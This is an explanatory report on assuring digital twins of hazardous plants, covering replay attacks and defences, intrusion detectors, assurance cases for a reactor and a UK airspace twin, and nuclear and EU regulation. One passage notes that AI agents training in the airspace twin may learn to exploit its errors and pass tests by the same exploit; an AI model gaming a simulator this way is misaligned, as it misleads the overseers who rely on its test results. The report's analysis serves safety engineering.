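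Forged commands act directly on the plant, so a thermometer that the attacker has not tampered with reveals them fastest. If a forged command cuts the coolant to its minimum, the vessel warms by 1 °C in ten seconds, although the twin predicted no change. But Voas and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the twin could operate the equipment while showing the operator false information about its state.

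### Why consistent false data escape the check

A check on prediction error compares the readings with the model, so it can't detect false readings that agree with the model. A replay attack can produce such readings by substituting genuine ones recorded earlier. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, in certain linear control systems under a replay attack, the kind of error check the PUR-1 twin uses eventually performs as if there were no attack. With the example threshold of 3.84, the check would raise an alarm on about 5% of readings with or without an attack, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

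Dahm and colleagues argue that a false reading close to the true value does no harm, so a detector only needs to act before the error becomes dangerous. But the detector doesn't know the true value and can measure only the difference between the reading and the prediction. In the reactor example, that difference stays at zero while the false reading ends up 16 °C below the true temperature.

One remedy, called watermarking, is to add a small random variation to the commands and check that the readings respond to it. The variation can be the same test signal that helped to identify the reactor, which changed the coolant flow by 0.2 either way. With genuine readings, 5½ minutes of data would give a coolant effect of about 0.5, with a typical error of roughly 0.1. Recorded readings would give a value near zero, because they can't respond to the new commands. Watermarking makes control slightly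 worse, and an attacker who can see the commands and has a copy of the model can defeat it by calculating the right response.

### Defences and their limits

Engineers can separate the twin from the plant's control network and send measurements out through a one-way link. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network so that AI systems don't need lasting access to that network. The one-way link at the PUR-1 reactor protects the reactor's controls, but it doesn't protect the twin from false measurements, and an operator may act on a forecast based on them. A twin that adjusts the plant automatically also needs a return path to send commands. The safest compromise is probably to let that path carry only one kind of message, such as a target temperature within a fixed range, and to check each message on the plant's side.

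Authentication lets the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. Voas and colleagues recommend public, standard encryption methods with separate integrity checks, because secret methods may be weak and have had little outside review. Theos and colleagues report that encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals from PUR-1 took about 390 milliseconds on average, including fetching the keys. If a command took as long to return, only 220 milliseconds of the one-second cycle would be left for computing. Authentication also can't show that a reading is true, because a thermometer that someone has tampered with can still send an authenticated false temperature.

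Independent sensors can expose a falsified reading if their data reaches the twin by a different route. For the reactor, the coolant's flow and its inlet and outlet temperatures show how much heat it is removing. If the vessel appears steady while the coolant removes less heat than the reaction should produce, the discrepancy needs investigation. CISA also wants staff to practise checking AI output against other sensors and their own senses. An attacker can defeat the comparison between sensors by falsifying all the measurements consistently, which is easier if the measurements pass through one gateway.

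An engineer can sign each approved version of the model with a private digital key, and the twin can reject any version without a valid signature. Voas and colleagues suggest a related method, in which users compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with a published value. They note that an attacker could also change the published value, and suggest keeping identical copies in separate places, such as offline backups. A signature doesn't show that the training data were free of tampering. It also doesn't cover numbers that the twin adjusts every ten seconds, so something outside the twin has to keep those numbers within their assessed range.

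The last defence is a shutdown system that the twin can't alter, with its own thermometer and no network path for changing its settings. Suppose an intruder manages to overheat the example reactor once in 1,000 years. If the same intruder can also disable the shutdown, only the relief valve is left, which fails 1 time in 100:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or 10 accidents per million years

The owners tolerate 4 per million years. If the intruder can't reach the shutdown and the shutdown fails on 0.4% of demands, the figure drops to 0.04 per million years. The attack rate of once in 1,000 years is only an assumption, and an attacker who succeeds once may try again, so isolating the shutdown matters more than estimating how rare attacks will be. Dahm and colleagues list Triton among past attacks on industrial systems. This malware, discovered in 2017, targeted a plant's safety controllers.

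### Using a twin to detect intrusions

A twin can also help reveal an attack, because false data must agree with every other signal the twin receives to go unnoticed. Dahm and colleagues tested this with data from the PUR-1 reactor. They used real recordings to build false signals that made the reactor appear to have shut down while it was still at high power. A neural network predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead from eight signals, and the detector raised an alarm when the network's average error over 5 or 60 seconds grew too large.

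The detector classified about 93% of the seconds in the attack data correctly and caught about 81% of the falsified seconds. Most of the misses came at the start of an attack, before the falsified power values began to fall. On normal data, it raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. In one test set the rate was 0.81%, which is about 29 seconds of false alarms an hour.

In the hardest case, the attack falsified the neutron count, its rate of change and all three control-rod positions. It did not alter the signals showing whether each rod was moving, and these contradicted the false positions. Falsifying those signals too would have removed the clearest contradiction.

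In a more recent evaluation, *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) used recordings from SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. They trained a twin only on normal operation and used it to predict readings up to ten steps ahead. Their detector adds up unusual prediction errors over time, so a lasting disagreement between predictions and readings triggers an alarm. They also tested it on HAI, another industrial testbed, and on BATADAL, a simulated water network, then repeated all three tests with the twin's data arriving ten steps late.

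| Data | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected, late data | False-alarm rate, late data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

The perfect score on SWaT is less impressive than it looks, because one alarm at any point during an attack counts as a detection. Kampourakis and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as how often the detector wrongly enters an alarm state. Each alarm lasts at least 10 steps and the detector then blocks new ones for 50, so it can start at most one alarm every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67%. If the reported rate counts alarm starts per step, the detector raised false alarms at this maximum rate in two of the tests with late data, and about once every 72 steps on SWaT with prompt data. A long attack would then probably coincide with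 a false alarm and count as detected.

Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that late data can make attacks more visible, which would explain why detections on BATADAL rose from 2 to 4. A simpler explanation is that the detector raised alarms more often. The HAI result with prompt data is more persuasive because the detector raised a false alarm only about once every 208 steps. An assessor should ask how many attacks the detector would catch if its alarms came at random times.

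Kampourakis and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't change the twin's model. A detector that runs on the twin's own computer offers little protection once an intruder controls that computer, so the detector should run on a separate one and keep its own records.

The response to an alarm can be dangerous too. Disconnecting the example reactor's twin while it is commanding full cooling could cause the accident the response was meant to prevent, unless a simple controller takes over at once. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes using a twin to check that automatic countermeasures are safe before they reach the plant, but that check also depends on the twin being intact.

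### What the official guidance covers

The NIST report by Voas and colleagues lists 14 considerations for deciding whether to trust a twin, most of which apply even without an attacker. They include accurate timestamps, checks on data passed between twins, and protection against counterfeit twins. For critical uses, the report suggests building several twins independently and putting their outputs to a vote. The checklist is useful but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a twin that controls a hazardous plant. NIST published the draft in April 2021 and the final version in February 2025, and its page for the report listed no later revision in March 2026.

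The voluntary joint guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 deals more directly with plant operation. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Owners should ask suppliers where their models run, whether they need an internet connection and how to switch AI features off.

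The US nuclear regulator's study, *Digital Twins for Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2023), examines how twins could help protect nuclear sites. A twin could track nuclear material, distinguish false alarms from real ones at the perimeter fence, and find gaps in a site's defences before it is built. The study identifies a shortage of realistic test data, especially for future plants, and a need to build cybersecurity into new sensors. It sets no requirements and doesn't change the regulator's guidance. A twin that can find gaps in a site's defences would also be useful to an intruder, so it would need at least as much protection as the reactor's twin.

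## Writing the assurance case and meeting regulators' requirements

By this stage the engineers have test results, stability margins, proofs, update records and defences against attack. An assessor has to decide whether these are enough to show that the plant is safe. The assurance case is a written argument that they are.

### Claims, evidence and counter-evidence

An assurance case begins with one main claim, such as "this twin can safely adjust the coolant valve", and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test report, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. If a twin's forecasts stayed within 1.5 °C of the readings in 30 tests, the team has to explain why those tests represent the conditions the twin will meet in service. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) also includes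 the context (what the system is, who uses it and where), the team's assumptions, and its reasons for choices such as the error measure.

Safety engineers call counter-evidence a defeater. A defeater can contradict a claim directly, as when a 31st test finds an error of 4 °C. It can also undermine the evidence for the claim, as when the engineers learn that all 30 tests took place just after cleaning. The forecasts may still be good when the cooling surface is dirty, but these tests didn't check that. The people who write a case usually want it to succeed, so somebody else should look for defeaters, and the case should record each one and how it was answered.

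### A short case for the example reactor

The main claim for the example reactor could be that the twin may set the coolant flow, through the safety filter, without raising the accident rate above 4 per million years. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Validity:** forecasts stay within 2 °C for two minutes, from 5 °C below the set point to 8 °C above it | Tests on the real vessel, with data that the engineers didn't use for calibration | Deposits have formed since the tests, which all used a clean surface |
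| **Stability:** with a gain of 1.05, the loop is stable while readings are at most 20 seconds old | Calculated range of stable gains, and a limit on the delay from model checking | The network sometimes delivers a reading 30 seconds late |
| **Limits:** the filter never lets the vessel go more than 6 °C above the set point | Proof for coolant effects of at least 0.4 and disturbances of up to 0.5 °C per step | The coolant's effect drops to 0.35, and full cooling can then hold only 4 °C |
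| **Updates:** no new model controls the valve until it passes its tests and an engineer approves it | Version records, test results and a rehearsed way back | Somebody can change the filter's stored numbers without using the procedure |
| **Shutdown:** it works independently of the twin and fails on at most 0.21% of demands | Design documents, a separate thermometer and regular tests | One calibration error affects both thermometers |

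The rows are inconsistent with each other, though each looks reasonable by itself. The validation tests covered coolant flows within 1 of normal, but the filter can raise the flow to 2 above normal. The filter could therefore push the plant outside the twin's validated range just when the vessel is hot, so the engineers need tests at full flow.

The disturbances don't match either. The calculation behind the 2 °C tolerance used a disturbance of 0.2 °C per step, but the filter allows for 0.5 °C. At 0.5 °C per step, a vessel that the twin estimates to be at the set point can be 6.3 °C above it after 100 seconds without a reading, and full cooling might then be too weak to bring it back. The twin therefore can't be relied on to replace readings during a two-minute gap, and the filter has to add cooling soon after the readings stop. The validation report and the filter's proof could both be correct,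 and this problem would still appear only when someone compared them.

Doubts about the shutdown deserve the most attention. Suppose the twin causes 0.09 demands a year, the lowest rate that engineers may assume, and 1 in 100 of these comes from a calibration error that also prevents the shutdown from detecting the danger. By the earlier calculation for a shared thermometer, that error alone would add 9 accidents per million years, more than twice the tolerable rate. Ordinary errors, which the shutdown can catch, would add as many accidents only if the twin caused another 0.43 demands a year, nearly five times its allowance. An assessor with limited time should start by checking how the two thermometers are calibrated.

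### The case for the UK airspace twin

Keane and colleagues describe a much larger assurance case, for a digital twin of the airspace above southern Britain. It comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. The twin covers flights between 19,500 and 66,000 feet that controllers direct from the London centre. AI agents practise air traffic control in it, instructing only simulated aircraft.

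The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data, and fidelity is how realistically and completely it represents the airspace. The team left out safety because the twin is for training and testing.

Eleven smaller claims are arranged in the order that data moves through the system. The team compares its cleaned data with the real world, the twin's replay of past flights with the cleaned data, and predicted flights with the replay. The last few claims concern the link to the AI agents and how people assess them. This order helps the team find where an error began. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. This error appears in the replay, so the team doesn't need to look for it in the predictor.

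The predictor combines BADA, a standard physical model of aircraft performance, with learned corrections for thrust, drag and airspeed. When it gives a single best prediction, its average error must be smaller than BADA's, both over six seconds (the interval between radar readings) and between one controller instruction and the next. The team makes separate claims for climbs, descents and each aircraft type, because a good overall average could hide poor predictions for one of them.

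The predictor can also generate many possible flights to show its uncertainty. Keane and colleagues compared generated descents of the Boeing 737-800 with real ones not used in training. In the table, the largest gap is the maximum difference, at any level, between the share of generated values below that level and the share of real values below it. The average shift is how far the generated values would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. The transition point is the altitude at which a descending aircraft changes how it controls its speed.

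| Quantity | Largest gap | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed above the transition point | 15.9 percentage points | 2.7 knots |
| Airspeed below it | 14.9 | 4.5 knots |
| Rate of descent above it | 14.5 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent below it | 14.9 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 15.8 | 32 seconds |

The team set no pass mark for these figures. BADA produces only one descent from each height, so it can't serve as a benchmark for a distribution. As a starting point, the team judges whether the distributions look alike and whether each version of the model improves on the last. That is reasonable in research, but it leaves "sufficient" undefined for this claim. In 32 seconds, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses more than 1,000 feet, the vertical separation that controllers must maintain.

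These measures also compare groups of flights, so they can't show how well the twin predicts any one flight. If someone paired each generated descent with a real one, the average difference in time would be at least 32 seconds and might be much more. The team's plan therefore includes a test of individual predictions, in which the real flight should fall inside the predicted 95% range 95% of the time. The plan also limits the width of that range, since a wide enough range would contain every flight.

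Another claim concerns GPT-5, a large language model that generates traffic scenarios for the agents. For scenarios without conflicts between aircraft, the team required a perfect score on tests that varied the number of aircraft, the number of routes and how often the routes cross. GPT-5 achieved this when a program flagged its mistakes, and came close without that feedback. Scenarios generated from requests such as "two aircraft in trail and a third crossing" are harder to check automatically, so the team wants air traffic controllers to score them.

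Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that the twin meets its goal. The assurance case is unfinished, and the twin can't reproduce holding patterns or conditional instructions. The predictor was trained on flights between July and September 2019, so the team also needs evidence that it works in winter and with current traffic.

A harder question is whether the twin and the agents can have separate assurance cases. The team assumes that they can, but accepts that the combination may behave in ways that neither case covers. An agent that trains in the twin may learn to exploit the twin's errors, as an optimiser does with a surrogate model. The team sets aside some scenarios for testing, but those run on the same predictor, so the agent could pass by exploiting the same errors.

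### What carries over to an industrial plant

The step-by-step comparison would work well for a reactor. Engineers could compare the thermometer with a reference instrument, the twin's estimate with the thermometer, and the forecast with later readings. They could make separate claims for start-up, steady running and the days after cleaning, as the airspace team does for different aircraft types. The team also wants its twin to warn agents when live data fall outside the range the twin covers, and this warning is at least as important for a plant.

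The evidence is harder to transfer. Project Bluebird has records of over 20 million flights, while the example reactor's cooling fails about once every ten years. Outperforming an existing model isn't enough for the reactor's twin, which could do so and still exceed its 2 °C tolerance. Project Bluebird's assurance case also doesn't have to show that a real control loop is stable, because no agent controls a real aircraft. Before its twin could move a valve, a chemical plant would need everything that Keane and colleagues would add for operational use: a safety argument with stricter thresholds, a search for ways the system could fail, and measures of extreme errors instead of averages.

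### Proposed practices and the evidence for them

DNV-RP-A204, from the Norwegian certification company DNV (2023), is the most procedural of the proposed practices. It sets requirements for developing and assuring a twin from the first concept through to operation. They cover the twin's quality, the risk of relying on its information, its installation and maintenance, and the maturity of the organisations that build and maintain it. Organisations matter because poor routines can make a sound twin fail, as happened with MISO's state estimator before the 2003 blackout. The amount of checking should also depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, as in the DNV practice that Björklund and colleagues followed for their seabed battery.

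King and Nicholson (2021), in *Digital Twins for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for existing ways to assure digital twins in these systems and found no substantive solutions. They then derived a set of principles, meant for any sector, using a form of grounded theory, a research method that builds general ideas from patterns in the source material. They evaluated the principles through reflection and peer review, which can show that specialists find them credible but not that they make a plant safer.

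The Alan Turing Institute's platform is a free tool for writing the assurance case, and the airspace team uses it. Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* explains that the platform links each claim to evidence and helps teams apply the Gemini Principles, a British set of aims for digital twins. Its case studies include work by the British Antarctic Survey and a project on twins of the heart and blood vessels. A tool like this makes it easy to spot claims with no evidence, but people still have to judge how good the evidence is.

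An owner could use DNV's practice to plan the checks, the principles to review the plan and the platform to record the argument. But no published study seems to show that any of the three reduces failures.

Such a study could count demands on the shutdown, but not accidents, which are too rare. At 4 per million years, 100 plants would have an average of 0.004 accidents in a decade. If twins caused 0.3 demands a year at each of 100 plants without the practice, and half as many at each of 100 plants with it, one year would typically produce about 30 demands in the first group and 15 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. Owners already have reason to record these events, so the main obstacle is probably getting them to share the records.

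### Nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied digital twins for several years without setting requirements specific to them. Its *Digital Twins* page, last updated in August 2025, lists reports from March 2021 onwards, and the latest two cover monitoring the condition of equipment. The first research project has finished, and the commission says it will keep assessing whether twins need their own guidance.

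One of those reports, *Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies* (Yadav, Wells and colleagues, 2022), lists 27 regulated activities that deserve attention if plants adopt twins, including operator licensing, changes to a plant's licence and routine equipment tests. The report creates no legal obligations. It notes that most twin projects under way or planned for the near term involved systems without a safety role.

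*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, covers control in more depth, although it isn't formal guidance either. It sorts uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how serious its failure would be. People have time to check the output when AI helps to design a safety system, but they may not when it optimises a control or protection algorithm. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failure. A twin that moves the example reactor's valve every ten seconds belongs in this most demanding group.

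The three regulators also say that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. This makes it hard to apply Braband and Schäbe's proposal to give a learned model its own share of the allowed failures. The regulators suggest getting reliability from the surrounding design, for example by using conventional equipment to limit the AI's output. For the reactor, the safety argument would then have to depend mostly on the filter and the shutdown.

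Even AI with no direct safety role can weaken that argument. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts extra demands on its protection system. Owners should therefore include a maintenance twin's effect in the demand calculation, even if the twin never sends a command.

Approval in one country doesn't guarantee approval in another, and evidence may not transfer between plants. *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, recommends assuming that training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a trial case together. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* describes a later sandbox that involved the HSE, whose remit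 includes chemical plants.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is running an international version, called RegLab, from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). The first exercise examined AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Its main conclusion was that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough when a failure could seriously affect safety. The plant also needs several layers of protection and good evidence about its data (NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*).

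Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. For decisions this serious, they suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep an AI system within the conditions it learned from. These conclusions are sensible, but they come from workshops about a hypothetical system, so they can't show how a regulator would judge a real application.

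The second exercise, in May 2026, considered AI agents that plan maintenance with and without human supervision. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says that a public report will follow and that the third exercise will cover remote operation. Neither topic is direct control of a reactor, so a company that wants to use a twin for direct control will have to base its assurance case largely on existing nuclear standards.

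### European law on safety components that learn

The European Union's binding rules include the new Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of machines in general, and the AI Act, which adds requirements for "high-risk" AI on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Both would have applied to a learned safety component in a machine. In July 2026, the EU changed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which ends most of that overlap.

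| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect and exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements must apply under the Machinery Regulation, and the AI Act's own requirements start for high-risk AI in several other kinds of product |

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, six categories need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* notes that this wording covers AI-based safety systems without mentioning AI. The wording clearly covers a shutdown trigger that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a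 neural network whose weights never change after sale, so a manufacturer should ask an assessor early.

The omnibus also redefines "safety component". A component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant only to optimise performance fails that test. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers health and safety, whatever its maker intended. An optimiser that can overheat the example reactor might therefore be a safety component. Its maker would probably reply that the independent shutdown removes the danger, and the shutdown's independence would then affect the optimiser's legal classification as well as the plant's safety.

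A chemical reactor may come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The omnibus removes only machinery from the AI Act's list of directly covered products, so pressure equipment stays on it. A learned safety component in a pressurised vessel could therefore have to meet the AI Act's own requirements from August 2028, while one that stops the vessel's motor-driven stirrer could come under the Machinery Regulation.

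Trade unions object to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, write for the European Trade Union Confederation that machinery will lack AI-specific rules until as late as August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

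Machinery's exemption is only partly responsible for the delay. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. The stronger objection is that the replacement rules could arrive late or offer less protection. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but agrees that the effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

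AI systems already on the market when the AI Act's requirements begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a twin's model every week counts as such a change. An owner who relies on the exemption should keep version records to support the claim that the twin's design hasn't changed significantly.

### Assurance cases that update from live data

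The assurance case for the example reactor could become false without anyone noticing. If deposits reduce the coolant's effect from 0.5 to 0.4 in six months, the filter's proof stops applying soon afterwards. With a review and a cleaning once a year, the case would be wrong for almost half of every year. The three nuclear regulators similarly warn that earlier confirmation of an AI system's performance can quickly become obsolete.

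Supporters of live assurance cases would therefore connect the claims to plant data. A program would estimate the coolant's effect daily and mark the claim about the filter as unsupported once the estimate fell below 0.4. The operators could then clean the vessel or reduce the twin's authority without waiting for the review.

Critics warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A live case can build this bias into software, because it monitors only the doubts its authors thought of. In the earlier example, where the twin adjusts its model to a faulty thermometer, the claim about validity would appear stronger every hour while the vessel ran too warm. A useful live case needs measurements that could prove it wrong, such as the heat the coolant removes, and someone outside the team to ask what it fails to monitor.

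Regulators would also have trouble approving an argument that keeps changing. Keane and colleagues report that the European and US aviation regulators consider real-time learning incompatible with current certification processes. They add that validation with live data lags behind events, since an error can appear only after the prediction has been wrong. In the earlier drift example, detecting a drop in the coolant's effect took more than an hour of readings, during which the assurance case would have shown no problem. Engineers could extrapolate from recent performance, but they would then have to assure the extrapolation method too.

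As a workable compromise, the regulator could approve a fixed argument, and live data would change only whether each claim currently holds. The program could reduce the twin's authority automatically, but only a person could increase it. For example, if the coolant's effect seemed to improve from 0.4 to 0.48, the filter would keep its 6 °C limit until an engineer had checked the evidence. This allows a quick response to evidence against a claim and prevents a faulty sensor from loosening the limits.

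If the program checks five claims every hour and each check has a 0.1% chance of failing by mistake, false alarms will needlessly remove the twin's authority about 44 times a year. Requiring two failed checks in a row would reduce this to about once in 23 years, if the mistakes are independent. But it would also leave the twin in control for an extra hour after a real problem, so the engineers would have to show that the filter and the shutdown can protect the vessel for that long.
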